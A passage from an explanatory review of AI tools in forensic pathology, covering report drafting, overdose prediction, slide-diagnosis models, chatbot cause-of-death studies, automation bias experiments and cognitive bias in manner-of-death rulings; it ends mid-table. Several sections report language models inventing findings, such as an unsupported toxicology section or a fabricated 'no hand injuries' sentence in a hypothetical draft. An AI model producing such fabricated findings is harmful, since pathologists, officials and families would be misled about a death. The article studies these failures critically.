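Most forensic pathologists still take notes by hand or dictate after the autopsy, and someone then types up the result. AutopsyAI, an application designed for gloved hands and noisy rooms, organises findings into a structured report during the examination. Its developers, Joshi, Pandey, Kakar and Pradhan, write in an abstract for the October 2025 meeting of the National Association of Medical Examiners that users in several US offices had documented more than 150 autopsies with it, supervised by a board-certified forensic pathologist. Early feedback suggests that documentation takes much less time, especially in routine autopsies, and that reports are more legible and complete.

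Feedback of this kind cannot provide an error rate. The abstract does not say how many drafts contained a wrong or invented sentence, or how long pathologists spent on corrections. "More complete" is also ambiguous, because a report also looks more complete when the program fills in a heading the pathologist skipped. A formal evaluation was under way in October 2025 in offices with different caseloads and staffing, but its results do not appear to be public yet. The developers consider the tool especially helpful in offices that are under-resourced or rely on temporary pathologists. But these offices have the fewest people to check a draft, and a temporary pathologist may have left by the time somebody questions it.

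Toxicology results pose a simpler problem, because laboratories often send them as PDF files and staff have to retype the values or pay for custom software. MDI Connect is a US programme in which death investigation offices, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several partners build shared data standards. In another abstract from the National Association of Medical Examiners meeting, Trofatter describes projects in which AI reads the PDF and enters the results into the office's case management system, with a record of where the data came from.

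Eighteen offices have taken part in MDI Connect, and Trofatter credits the programme as a whole with reducing errors and duplicate data entry. She gives no accuracy figure for the AI, but an office could produce one in an afternoon by comparing a few hundred entries with the original files. This would be worth doing because a misplaced decimal point could change a blood alcohol level from 0.03% to 0.30%, making the man at the foot of the stairs appear very drunk when he was nearly sober.

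### Flagging overdoses from investigators' reports

Confirming an overdose can take months because it depends on toxicology, the autopsy and sometimes further inquiries, but the investigator's written account of the scene is usually ready within days. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, used such accounts to predict which deaths the New York City medical examiner's office would certify as overdoses. They had 9,263 reports, of which 64.7% concerned overdoses, and the team included staff from the office. The predictions are meant to provide an early count for public health, and the death certificate is still issued only after the full investigation.

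The best version of their system works in two steps. A first program copies, word for word, every sentence that bears on one of 18 features, such as an earlier overdose, opioid use or a cut straw at the scene. A language model then receives the full report and the copied sentences and answers yes or no. Because the first program only copies, it cannot add evidence that isn't in the report, but it can still pick the wrong sentences.

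On 927 test reports, the system was right 84.9% of the time. SPOT, an existing set of rules that depends on staff entering the features by hand, was right 73.6% of the time. The system therefore made about 140 mistakes, compared with 245 for SPOT. Always answering "overdose" would have been right 64.5% of the time, about 20 points less than the system. That gap shrinks to about five points among the 545 test reports for which experts had recorded the features, where 82% of the deaths were overdoses and the system was right 87.3% of the time.

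Two of the mistakes that Gupta and colleagues describe involved overdose deaths for which the model's output was no. In one case, the investigator had found a cut red straw, a loose blue pill and powder in the wrapper of a cigarette packet, while the family denied any drug use. The first program copied out the right sentences, but the model's output was still no. In the other case, the first program selected only the sentences stating that there were no illicit drugs at the scene and that the family knew of no drug use.

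A reader could catch the first mistake from the copied sentences. In the second case, the copied sentences all support the wrong answer, and only someone who opened the full report would see a reason to doubt it. Gupta and colleagues want experts to correct the selected evidence before the model makes its prediction. Expert feedback raised the sentence-selection score (F1, which combines precision and recall) from 0.60 to 0.68, but many sentences were still missing or wrongly chosen. All the reports came from one jurisdiction, and investigators elsewhere may describe scenes differently.

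### Summarising a case

There is little evidence on how well AI tools summarise death investigation files. The closest comes from forensic psychiatry, where experts also write opinions for courts from long files. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, a review of that field, includes a case study by Petroni and colleagues in which GPT-4o summarised and organised forensic material well but needed an expert to interpret it. The review gives no figures for hallucinations or omissions in the case study, and no comparison with human performance.

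Omissions are probably the greater danger in a summary. If the medical records of the man on the stairs run to 400 pages and one entry mentions blackouts, a summary that leaves out that entry reads as smoothly as one that includes it. A pathologist who relied on the summary would miss a possible reason for the fall and have no cue to look for it.

*The Language of Autopsy, and How to Translate It* (Bristow, 2026) describes a separate use of AI. A Stanford team is exploring it for turning autopsy reports into language a bereaved family can follow. The official report stays unchanged, and a mistake in the family's version would not alter the death certificate, but it could leave relatives with a false idea of why someone died.

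### SongCi

SongCi connects microscope slides with text. Shen, Lian and colleagues describe it in *Large-vocabulary forensic pathological analyses via prototypical cross-modal contrastive learning* (2024). They built it from 2,228 whole-slide images, each paired with a written description of how the organ looked to the naked eye. The pairs came from three forensic centres and covered nine organs and 471 diagnoses. According to Montana and colleagues, they represent 228 dead people, or about ten slides per person.

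The system first cuts a slide into small patches and matches each patch to one of 933 typical patterns, such as bleeding, scarring or autolysis, that it formed during training without labels. A separate text model converts the description of the organ into numbers. SongCi then merges slide and description into one long list of numbers, *a*. The pathologist types in the diagnoses worth considering, and the text model converts each of them into a list *b*. The score for a diagnosis is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

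similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. SongCi ranks the candidates by this score.

Average recall (the share of correct diagnoses found) was 0.823 at the centre that supplied the training cases, but 0.778 and 0.770 at the two outside centres. Precision also fell, from 0.814 to 0.773 and 0.742. Montana and colleagues conclude that such models are feasible but do not yet transfer fully between institutions.

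A drop of five points is small for medical AI. The results are much worse for diagnoses absent from the training centre, with a recall of 0.418 at one outside centre and 0.292 at the other. Only 34 of the 471 diagnoses occurred at all three centres, so an office that adopted SongCi would probably often see diagnoses that were missing from the tool's training data. SongCi still equalled or beat six competing models on this test, which suggests that the task itself is hard.

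Shen and colleagues also compared SongCi with five forensic pathology staff, from an assistant to two seniors with more than 15 years' experience. SongCi had higher recall than the better of the two seniors (0.836 against 0.797) but lower precision (0.832 against 0.878), and it did better than the other four staff on both measures. SongCi took about 22 minutes, while the staff took between 5 and 15 hours. The team chose the 100 test samples because their diagnoses were unambiguous, so the test excluded the cases in which a pathologist would most want a second opinion. Because the staff worked without SongCi, the test also cannot show whether pathologists do better when they use it.

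SongCi can rank only the diagnoses that somebody types in. If the pathologist does not think of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), it will not be on the list, and another diagnosis will come first. The description of the organ also comes from a pathologist, who may have had a diagnosis in mind when writing it. Agreement between SongCi and the pathologist is therefore weaker support for a diagnosis than agreement between two people who examined the case separately.

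SongCi explains its ranking by highlighting the slide regions and words that most influenced it. For one cirrhotic liver, the words included "coarse", "intersection" and "changed". "Coarse" fits the lumpy surface of such a liver, but the other two are less clearly related to cirrhosis. Even a correct answer only diagnoses one organ and does not establish the cause of death.

### Language models on whole autopsy cases

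Some of the same researchers have since moved on to complete cases. *FEAT* (Shen and Zhang, 2025) presents a multi-agent system for automated cause-of-death analysis, a more ambitious aim than decision support. In such a system, several language-model processes each handle part of a task and pass text to one another. This can keep a long case manageable, but if an early process invents a finding, the next may receive it as if it were part of the record.

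A more detailed study, *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), tested four general-purpose chatbots on 118 real Chinese cases. The researchers removed the analysis and conclusion from each report and translated the rest into English. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to write the missing parts. Two senior forensic pathologists, who did not know which model had written each answer, compared the results with the originals and scored the reasoning and the conclusion from 1 to 5.

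Most scores fell between 3 and 5. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for reasoning than GPT-4o and Gemini, but there was no statistically significant difference between the four models' scores for their conclusions. Fu and colleagues rightly warn that similar scores do not make the conclusions reliable. They also ran a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 on a local computer with 30 of the cases, and it identified the main cause of death in 28.

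These are good results for models not built for forensic work. The task was easier than casework, though, because the models received written findings from a pathologist who had already decided which organs to examine, what to sample and what was worth describing. The cases came from a government library of reference examples, which are likely to be clearer than average. The library is also public, so the models' training text may have included some of the original conclusions.

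The models' reasoning was weakest for deaths involving both injury and disease. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning received full marks in 26% of these cases, GPT-4o's in 11% and Gemini's in none. The man on the stairs, who had a fractured skull and narrowed arteries, is an example of such a case.

The two pathologists also checked the models' reports for hallucinations and found factual errors in 27 of GPT-4o's reports, 26 of Gemini's, 23 of DeepSeek-R1's and 21 of o3's. Between 9 and 15 of each model's reports contained fabricated information, such as a toxicology section in a case with no mention of toxicological tests. Out of 118 cases, 27 is 22.9%, but Fu and colleagues give 31.9%. Their other percentages for these four models are too high by the same factor, which would fit a total of about 85 cases. Depending on which total is right, the share of reports with a factual error was between 18% and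 25% for o3 and between a fifth and a third for the other three models.

In one case, Gemini's report described scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and left elbow as scalds from long immersion in hot water. Nothing in the case file supported this, and the microscopic findings ruled it out, because heat coagulates the collagen in the skin and the collagen was normal. In another case, Gemini's analysis left out the file's record that tests had found no alcohol or common poisons, so it never excluded poisoning.

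Offices that cannot send case files to an outside company may prefer to run a model on their own computers. The local version of DeepSeek-R1 produced fabricated information in 7 of 30 reports (23%), compared with 15 of 118 (13%) for the full version. The sample is too small to show whether the local version is less accurate, but an office should not assume that the two are equally accurate. All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but an office would have to repeat the test to find out.

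A model's score also depends on whether the cause of death is taken to be the underlying cause, such as lung cancer, or the immediate cause, such as respiratory failure. *Diagnostic Performance of a Large Language Model* separates the two in its study of cause-of-death answers based on clinical history, postmortem CT findings, or both.

### Calculating the time since death

A chatbot can explain theory correctly but fail to apply it. In *Artificial intelligence in forensic science*, Giovannini, Santelli and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 15 questions about the postmortem interval, and three forensic pathologists scored the answers for focus, accuracy and completeness. Three of the five answers to theory questions, such as how quickly a body stiffens, earned full marks for accuracy, but all ten answers to applied questions got the lowest possible mark.

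Five of the applied questions concerned the Henssge nomogram, a chart that pathologists use to estimate the time since death from body temperature, air temperature and weight. The chart is a graphical solution of an equation for the cooling of a body:

(T_body − T_air) / (37.2 − T_air) = 1.25e^(Bt) − 0.25e^(5Bt)

Here *t* is the time in hours, and for air temperatures up to about 23°C, B = 0.0284 − 1.2815 × weight^(−0.625). One question described an 80 kg person with a rectal temperature of 35°C in 15°C surroundings. This makes B about −0.054 and *t* roughly 4.6 hours. At 120 kg and the same temperatures, *t* is about 7 hours, because a heavier body cools more slowly. Clothing or running water requires a correction to the weight.

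ChatGPT sometimes introduced the nomogram correctly but then gave a figure far from the right one. Without a calculator, a language model predicts what an answer usually looks like, so it can easily give a plausible number of hours that is wrong. Giovannini and colleagues point out that connecting the model to a calculation program would address this weakness.

The paper appeared in August 2026, but the team questioned ChatGPT-3.5 on a single day in July 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots. An office doesn't need a chatbot for the Henssge estimate anyway, since a spreadsheet solves the equation and gives the same answer every time.

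### Verbal autopsy

Language models also assign causes of death in verbal autopsy, a method used where many people die at home without a doctor. A trained interviewer asks relatives about the symptoms and events before the death, and a physician or a program infers the cause. *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* describes an older program, InterVA-5. Experts set the probability of each symptom for each cause, and the program applies Bayes' rule to find the most likely cause. It uses only the structured questionnaire, so a language model might help by processing what the relatives say in their own words.

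*Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with physicians on 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone. Physicians' coding is the current best practice, but physicians also judge the cause without examining the body. *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* uses a firmer reference standard, the biologically confirmed causes of death of children in six African countries. In *LAVA* (2025), a similar system, the model must choose exactly one cause from a fixed list and justify it in one sentence.

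Verbal autopsy is meant to produce population statistics. If a program counts 50 malaria deaths as pneumonia and 50 pneumonia deaths as malaria, the national totals are correct even though 100 individual answers are wrong. A health ministry can accept those errors when it needs only the totals. A good result in verbal autopsy is therefore no reason to trust a language model with an individual death certificate.

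### How one sentence can change a ruling

Suppose the pathologist who examines the man on the stairs uses a drafting tool. She dictates the skull fracture, the blood around the brain and the bruise on his upper arm. A telephone call interrupts her before she gets to the hands, and she forgets to come back to them. The draft contains this passage:

> The outer side of the left upper arm has a purple bruise 3 cm across. The hands and forearms show no injuries. The back of the skull is fractured, with bleeding over the surface of the brain.

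The second sentence has no basis in the dictation. The model produced it because reports on falls often contain such a sentence after a description of the arms.

The official who receives the report and determines the manner of death may not be a pathologist. The bruise on the man's upper arm leaves open whether somebody grabbed him. The invented sentence about his uninjured hands suggests that he did not fight anyone off, so the official attributes the bruise to the banister and rules the death an accident. Without that sentence, the official could have noticed that the report did not describe the hands and asked the pathologist to examine them while the body was still in the mortuary. Scraped knuckles or a torn fingernail might have led to a homicide investigation. After a cremation, such injuries could be seen only in photographs, if any had been taken.

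The pathologist may well miss the sentence when she reads the draft, because it is true of most falls, it sounds like her own reports, and a week later she may not remember whether she looked at the hands. Ordinary report templates carry a similar risk, because many contain preset phrases for normal findings. But a preset phrase always appears in the same place, so users can learn to check it, whereas a language model may add a different sentence each time.

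Montana and colleagues propose a design that would make such additions easier to catch. The model would write only from a list of verified findings and link each sentence to the slide region or test result that supports it. A separate program with fixed rules would then flag or withhold any sentence that lacked support or went beyond the evidence. If a drafting tool linked sentences to dictation in the same way, the sentence about the hands would have had no source. The design is still a concept, and nobody has tested it on real cases. Such links also would not catch omissions, so a draft that left out the bruise would pass.

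## How experts come to defer to a machine's answer

A wrong label or an invented sentence does harm only if the pathologist fails to catch it. Experiments on whether doctors catch such errors come mostly from hospital medicine, but researchers in forensic pathology have studied a related problem: how much an account of the circumstances influences the ruling on manner of death. Applying either set of findings to AI in the mortuary takes some inference, because the hospital experiments did not use forensic cases and the forensic experiments did not use AI.

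### Estimating tumour cells with and without AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first systematic study of automation bias and anchoring in pathology. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience.

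The task was to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image of tissue. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates differ widely. Judging the narrowing of a coronary artery by eye is similar in this respect.

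Each participant first estimated 20 pictures alone. After a two-week break to let memories fade, they estimated the same pictures again with an AI prediction on the screen, along with marks on the cells the program had detected and example images to explain its output. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the pictures. The AI was a real model, trained on one collection of breast cancer images and applied to pictures from three collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the pictures and made substantial errors on the rest, so the participants faced the kind of mistakes a program makes on unfamiliar material.

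Participants working alone were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, those averages fell to 11.7 and 12.2. The overall improvement of about 2.4 points was statistically significant, but everyone worked alone first and with the AI second. No comparison group did both rounds alone, so part of the improvement could come from seeing the pictures a second time.

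### What the 7% rate counts

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%. The rate is based on cases in which a participant estimated the share of tumour cells correctly alone but incorrectly with the AI, whose own estimate was wrong. It is not the share of wrong AI outputs that experts accepted. The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. For example, if the true share is 15%, a participant who answers 20% alone and then, two weeks later, answers 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% would count as one such case.

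The team divided the 38 instances by all 560 AI-assisted estimates (28 people times 20 pictures). That total includes pictures on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate depends on how often the AI erred as well as how readily people followed it. An office needs the erroneous acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 pictures, participants would have seen 140 wrong outputs and accepted 27% of them. If it had been wrong on only two, the rate would be 68%.

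The same caution applies when Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% with rates of 6% to 11% from other medical specialties. Similar percentages show similar behaviour only if the systems were wrong about equally often.

Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI, because someone who rates a picture at 24% may rate it at 27% two weeks later. A control group that rated the pictures twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

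*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, compares the 38 harmful reversals with the 29 that corrected a mistake. In all 67 cases, participants crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The average error fell, but these changes produced more wrong decisions about the threshold than right ones. Forensic pathology also uses thresholds, such as the 75% narrowing that can support a coronary cause of death, and a tool that improves the average estimate may still lead pathologists to put borderline cases on the wrong side of one.

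### Weight of advice

Counting reversals misses the cases in which an expert moves part of the way towards a wrong answer. Psychologists measure that movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates the time since death at 12 hours, sees a tool's estimate of 20 hours, and settles on 16. She has moved 4 of the 8 hours between her estimate and the tool's, so the weight she gave the tool's estimate is 4/8 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. If she had gone down to 10 hours, the weight would be −0.25.

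A weight of 0.5 is not in itself an error. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best single estimate is their average, because a mistake in one direction will often cancel a mistake in the other. Where one source is more accurate, it deserves more weight. With *a* as the pathologist's typical error and *b* as the tool's, and no systematic tendency in either to guess high or low, the best weight for the tool is:

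a² / (a² + b²)

If a pathologist and the tool are both typically off by 4 hours when estimating time of death, the best weight for the tool's estimate is 0.5. For a fresh body, the tool might be off by only 2 hours, which raises its best weight to 0.8. For a decomposed body, it might be off by 8 hours, which lowers the weight to 0.2. A pathologist who always averages the two estimates equally therefore relies too little on the tool in the first case and too much in the second, though her behaviour looks equally balanced in both. These weights also assume that her errors and the tool's are independent. If both start from the same faulty thermometer reading, they will err in the same direction, and averaging will not correct the error.

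People usually give advice less weight than this reasoning justifies. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general, but 0.54 for general practitioners who received cancer risk estimates from an algorithm. Their own participants averaged 0.51 on a modified scale, which always falls between 0 and 1 and counts any change of answer, including one away from the advice. Someone who first answered 30%, was advised 40% and ended at 20% would score 0.33 on this scale, but −1 under the original formula.

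The team checked whether participants moved towards the AI's figure by fitting a statistical model that predicts each AI-assisted estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's figure. The model gave the first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. This is good evidence that the AI influenced participants, but 0.44 may overstate how much, because people tend to get nearer the truth when they look at a picture a second time. If the AI's figure is also near the truth, that improvement will look like the AI's influence.

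Participants distinguished between good and bad advice to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so they still moved towards the worse figures.

An office can measure the tool's influence on a pathologist only if she records her own estimate before seeing the tool's. If she sees 20 hours on the screen and then writes down 16, nobody can tell whether she would otherwise have written 12 or 16.

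### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points against 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 widely scattered cases in each group, the difference could easily be chance. They have stronger evidence that time pressure increases reliance. Across all pictures, the average reliance score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

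A ten-second timer also poorly reproduces the pressure of a mortuary backlog, which comes from the number of bodies waiting and lasts for months. The experiment makes it plausible that overworked pathologists rely more on a tool, but it doesn't show how much more.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The estimated difference between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 was 0.18 on the reliance scale, although the least experienced group had only two people. Greater confidence in the unaided estimate was also associated with slightly less reliance, but this result was borderline statistically significant.

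Participants felt more certain with the AI than without it (3.64 versus 3.30 on a five-point scale), and the more certain they felt after seeing its answer, the closer their own answers were to it. Their confidence may have made them less careful, or they may have felt confident because their answers matched the AI's. Either way, if a pathologist says she was sure after seeing an AI's output, that is only weak evidence that she checked it.

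### When the machine repeats the expert's mistake

A second opinion is most useful when it contradicts a wrong first opinion. If it repeats the mistake, the expert is likely to stop looking. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this effect false confirmation and studied it in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using the answers of the same 28 participants.

The analysis covered cases in which the participant's unaided first estimate and AI-assisted final estimate were both off by more than five points. In 78 of them, the AI's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, it was further away. When the AI's figure was close, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the participant's first estimate. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when they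 and the AI shared a mistake, with average confidence of 3.87 in the first group and 3.24 in the second.

The comparison is uneven because the team included a case in the first group only if the final estimate was also wrong in the same direction. This excluded people who corrected themselves even though the AI agreed with them. The team applied no such rule to the second group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But an experiment with physicians that Rosbach and colleagues cite is consistent with the finding. The physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections, and almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two thirds of all errors in the experiment.

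In forensic pathology, a tool and the pathologist using it could realistically make the same mistakes, because a tool trained on pathologists' labels reproduces their habits. A pathologist may mistake an answer that reflects her own tendencies for independent support.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Real AI systems make errors too rarely and unpredictably for researchers to easily study how people respond to those errors, so some researchers plant errors themselves. Rosbach and colleagues mention a study in which experts reviewed computer-generated labels for dividing cells and failed to reject a significant number of deliberately false ones.

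In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

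Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

These figures look far worse than the 7% in the tumour cell experiment, mainly because they cover only the cases with a wrong suggestion. The first ten suggestions were also correct, which may have built trust. A forensic office could create the same conditions by trying a new tool on its easiest cases first. The experiment does not measure the accuracy of any real program, and its age matters little for a finding about how people react to wrong suggestions.

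### What a story does to a ruling

Forensic pathologists already work with suggestions from other people. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) tested whether such information changes rulings on manner of death. They emailed a fictional case to 713 members of the National Association of Medical Examiners, and 133 replied. In the case, a child of three and a half arrived at hospital close to death and died soon afterwards. The child had a skull fracture, bleeding over the brain and bruises. The caretaker reported finding the child unresponsive on the living room floor.

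All 133 participants received the same medical findings. For 65 of them, the child was Black and the caretaker was the mother's boyfriend, and for the other 68, the child was White and the caretaker was the grandmother.

| Ruling | Black child, mother's boyfriend (65) | White child, grandmother (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 23 (35%) | 9 (13%) |
| Accident | 4 (6%) | 19 (28%) |
| Undetermined | 38 (58%) | 40 (59%) |

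Kukucka and Famulegun (2024), in *"Not Scientific" to Whom?*, describe the first group as about 12 times more likely to rule the death a homicide. That figure is an odds ratio for the 55 people who chose homicide or accident, and with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 46. Among all participants, the share who ruled homicide was 2.7 times as high in the first group as in the second. More than half of each group chose "undetermined", which Kukucka, who also worked on the original study, considers the most justifiable answer.

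Dror and colleagues also examined Nevada death certificates for children under six from 2009 to 2019. Among deaths certified as either accident or homicide, 36% of Black children's deaths and 24% of White children's deaths were certified as homicides. The difference was barely statistically significant, and nobody knows how many of the deaths were actually homicides. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that the true rates may differ between the two groups, so the certificates are consistent with bias but cannot demonstrate it.

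### The dispute over the study

The study drew fierce criticism. According to Kukucka's account in the magazine For the Defense, James Gill, then president of NAME, argued that the data were invalid because some of the respondents might not have been board-certified forensic pathologists. This objection deserved an answer because it challenged the study's factual claim that all of them were certified. Dror replied that the study concerned decisions on manner of death, which people with various qualifications make, and that certification does not protect anyone from bias. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether certified pathologists would have shown the effect to the same degree.

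In a separate letter, 86 forensic pathologists, including Gill, raised what seems the most serious objection, that the experiment wrongly treated the caretaker's identity as irrelevant. New Thinking, which is sympathetic to Dror, quotes them as citing a study in which the odds ratio for abuse was 169.2 when the caretaker was a boyfriend and 0.34 when it was a grandmother. On this view, the participants used relevant information correctly. The critics also pointed out that race and caretaker changed together, so the experiment could not show racial bias.

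Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) replied in *Authors' Response to Peterson et al Commentary on* that their study had tested whether irrelevant context in general influences decisions, not whether race specifically does. The original paper had already acknowledged that the data could not separate the effect of race from that of the caretaker. On relevance, they argued that statistics about boyfriends in general cannot establish what one boyfriend did. They added that such statistics may reinforce themselves, because investigators who suspect boyfriends more will identify more of them as abusers, which raises the figure that later investigators cite. The critics countered that every medical diagnosis applies general statistics to an individual.

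Probabilities for a group are relevant to an individual case, and a pathologist who must choose a manner of death cannot ignore the circumstances. But a court may take the word "homicide" on a certificate as a conclusion drawn from the body, when the pathologist based it partly on who was looking after the child. The critics' letter itself called the ruling "not a 'scientific' determination" and described its purpose as public health statistics. Experts often disagree even without suggestive context. Kukucka and Famulegun cite a study in which 152 experts ruled on 30 scenarios, and fewer than 70% agreed on an answer in 17 of them.

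The association also demanded a retraction and complained to University College London, where Dror worked. Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out ‘Emotional’ Response to Controversial Study* reports that the university investigated and dismissed the complaint. Dror's presentation for the US National Academies, *Cognitive bias*, adds that the journal had another reviewer check the statistics, and that the reviewer found them correct.

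The dispute about race does not apply to a second experiment. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf, Phillips and colleagues (2022) gave participants identical autopsy findings from deaths by a single gunshot, with a context that suggested either suicide or homicide. Participants' final decision was homicide 25 times in the suicide context and 181 times in the homicide context. Many had first reached a different conclusion from the autopsy and changed it to fit the context. Some of that change is legitimate, since manner of death often depends on circumstances, but it shows how much the context can influence the final ruling.

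### How a police account returns as a second opinion

Whether or not context is relevant, a pathologist should count it only once. Software makes it easy to count the same information twice.

In the earlier example, a police officer says on the telephone that the man on the stairs was drunk and fell. The officer's account also goes into the investigator's report, which the office feeds into a language model along with the autopsy findings. The model outputs "Manner: accident" and a fluent paragraph about alcohol and a loose carpet. The pathologist already leans towards an accident and now has what looks like a second opinion, but both opinions rest on the same telephone call.

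Suppose the injuries alone leave accident and homicide equally likely, and the police account, if reliable, makes an accident four times as likely as a homicide. The odds of an accident go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the model's output is based on the same account but the pathologist treats it as fresh evidence of the same strength, she multiplies by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%, without having learned anything new about the death.

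The official who later determines the manner of death may see that the pathologist and the software agree, without knowing that both relied on the officer's account. If the officer was wrong, the agreement hides the mistake. A tool that receives only the scan or the slide avoids this particular problem.

The input can be much more suggestive than a remark about drinking. Kukucka and Famulegun describe the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death after her two-year-old daughter died. The child had fallen down a flight of stairs two days before she died. Two police officers told the pathologist before the autopsy that Lucio had allegedly confessed to abuse, and they then attended it. The pathologist ruled the death a homicide. No AI was involved, but a program summarising such a case file today would receive the alleged confession as text and could easily return "findings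 consistent with inflicted injury" without indicating which words came from the police.

Training can introduce the same bias even when a tool never receives the police report. If a developer trains a program on certificates like those from Nevada, and pathologists ruled homicide too readily for some children, the program will learn that pattern as correct. This can happen even if the child's race is left out of the data, because an address or the caretaker's relationship to the child may carry much of the same information. New certificates written with the program's help then become training data for the next version. Dror and colleagues described a similar loop in human experience, in which past rulings create an expectation that shapes later ones. A program could spread this loop to every office that buys the product.

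This account is an inference from experiments on context and on AI advice, none of which tested a tool that receives police narratives. The double counting follows from the arithmetic, but it is unknown how often pathologists would make this error. The order in which they receive information probably matters a good deal.

### Rejecting good advice

Experts can also rely on AI too little. In their earlier report on the tumour cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues describe participants as largely unwilling to adopt an AI recommendation that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the recommendation was correct. They suggest that automation bias may not be the main bias in AI-assisted medical decisions, and cite other work in which psychologists who reported more expertise were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their own opinion. A senior pathologist's experience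 can therefore lead her to reject a tool's correct advice as well as its errors.

When Pigaiani and colleagues tested the coronary tool, one senior pathologist's estimates of narrowing by eye were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, while the tool's average error on a larger set of sections was 3.2. If these errors are typical and independent, the best weight for the tool's figure is about 0.87, so a pathologist who sees 80% where the tool gives 70% should end up near 71%. If she settles on 75%, she may feel that she has given the tool's figure enough weight, but she has lost much of its accuracy.

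If a pathologist whose typical error is 8.2 points averages her estimate with that of a tool whose typical error is 3.2, and their errors are independent, the typical error of the result is the square root of (0.5 × 8.2)² + (0.5 × 3.2)², or 4.4 points. This is worse than using the tool alone. The best weighting would reduce the error to 3.0, only slightly better than the tool's. With independent errors, a simple average is less accurate than the better estimate alone when one typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other. These numbers apply to the clean, selected sections in the test. On a torn or decomposed section, the tool may be less accurate than the pathologist, and an equal split would then give it too much weight.

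*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed greater gains. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

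People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, a pathologist who reads wounds well could benefit even from a mediocre wound classifier, because she would know when to ignore it. A coroner without medical training has the most to gain from an accurate tool but is the least able to tell when it has failed.

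## Defining what a tool may and may not decide

To be useful, a rule about an AI tool has to be specific enough for an auditor to tell when a pathologist has broken it. Calling a tool "supplementary" isn't enough, because pathologists could copy every output into their reports without breaking any rule. In June 2026, *PROBabLE Futures*, a Responsible AI UK research project on AI in law enforcement, launched a public map of 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across the criminal justice system of England and Wales. The team found that the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to check the outputs, often exists in name only.

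### Writing an intended-use statement

An intended-use statement sets out the task, inputs and users for which an office approves a tool, and the limits on its use. Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, lists good starting questions: what exactly the tool does, who uses it, what data it relies on, what it produces and which decisions it might influence. The office also needs to decide which cases to exclude, which claims nobody may base on the output, and who may override it. *Accountability for large language models in health care* proposes a similar document for hospitals, a charter that ties each commitment to evidence a reviewer can request.

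For the coronary tool that Pigaiani and colleagues built, a statement could look like this:

| Part | Rule | How an auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Measure the narrowing of one coronary artery on one cross-section, in per cent | Compare the tool's log with the slide labels |
| Inputs | Whole-slide images made with the scanner and stain that the office tested, without folds, tears or blur | Reopen 20 images from the log |
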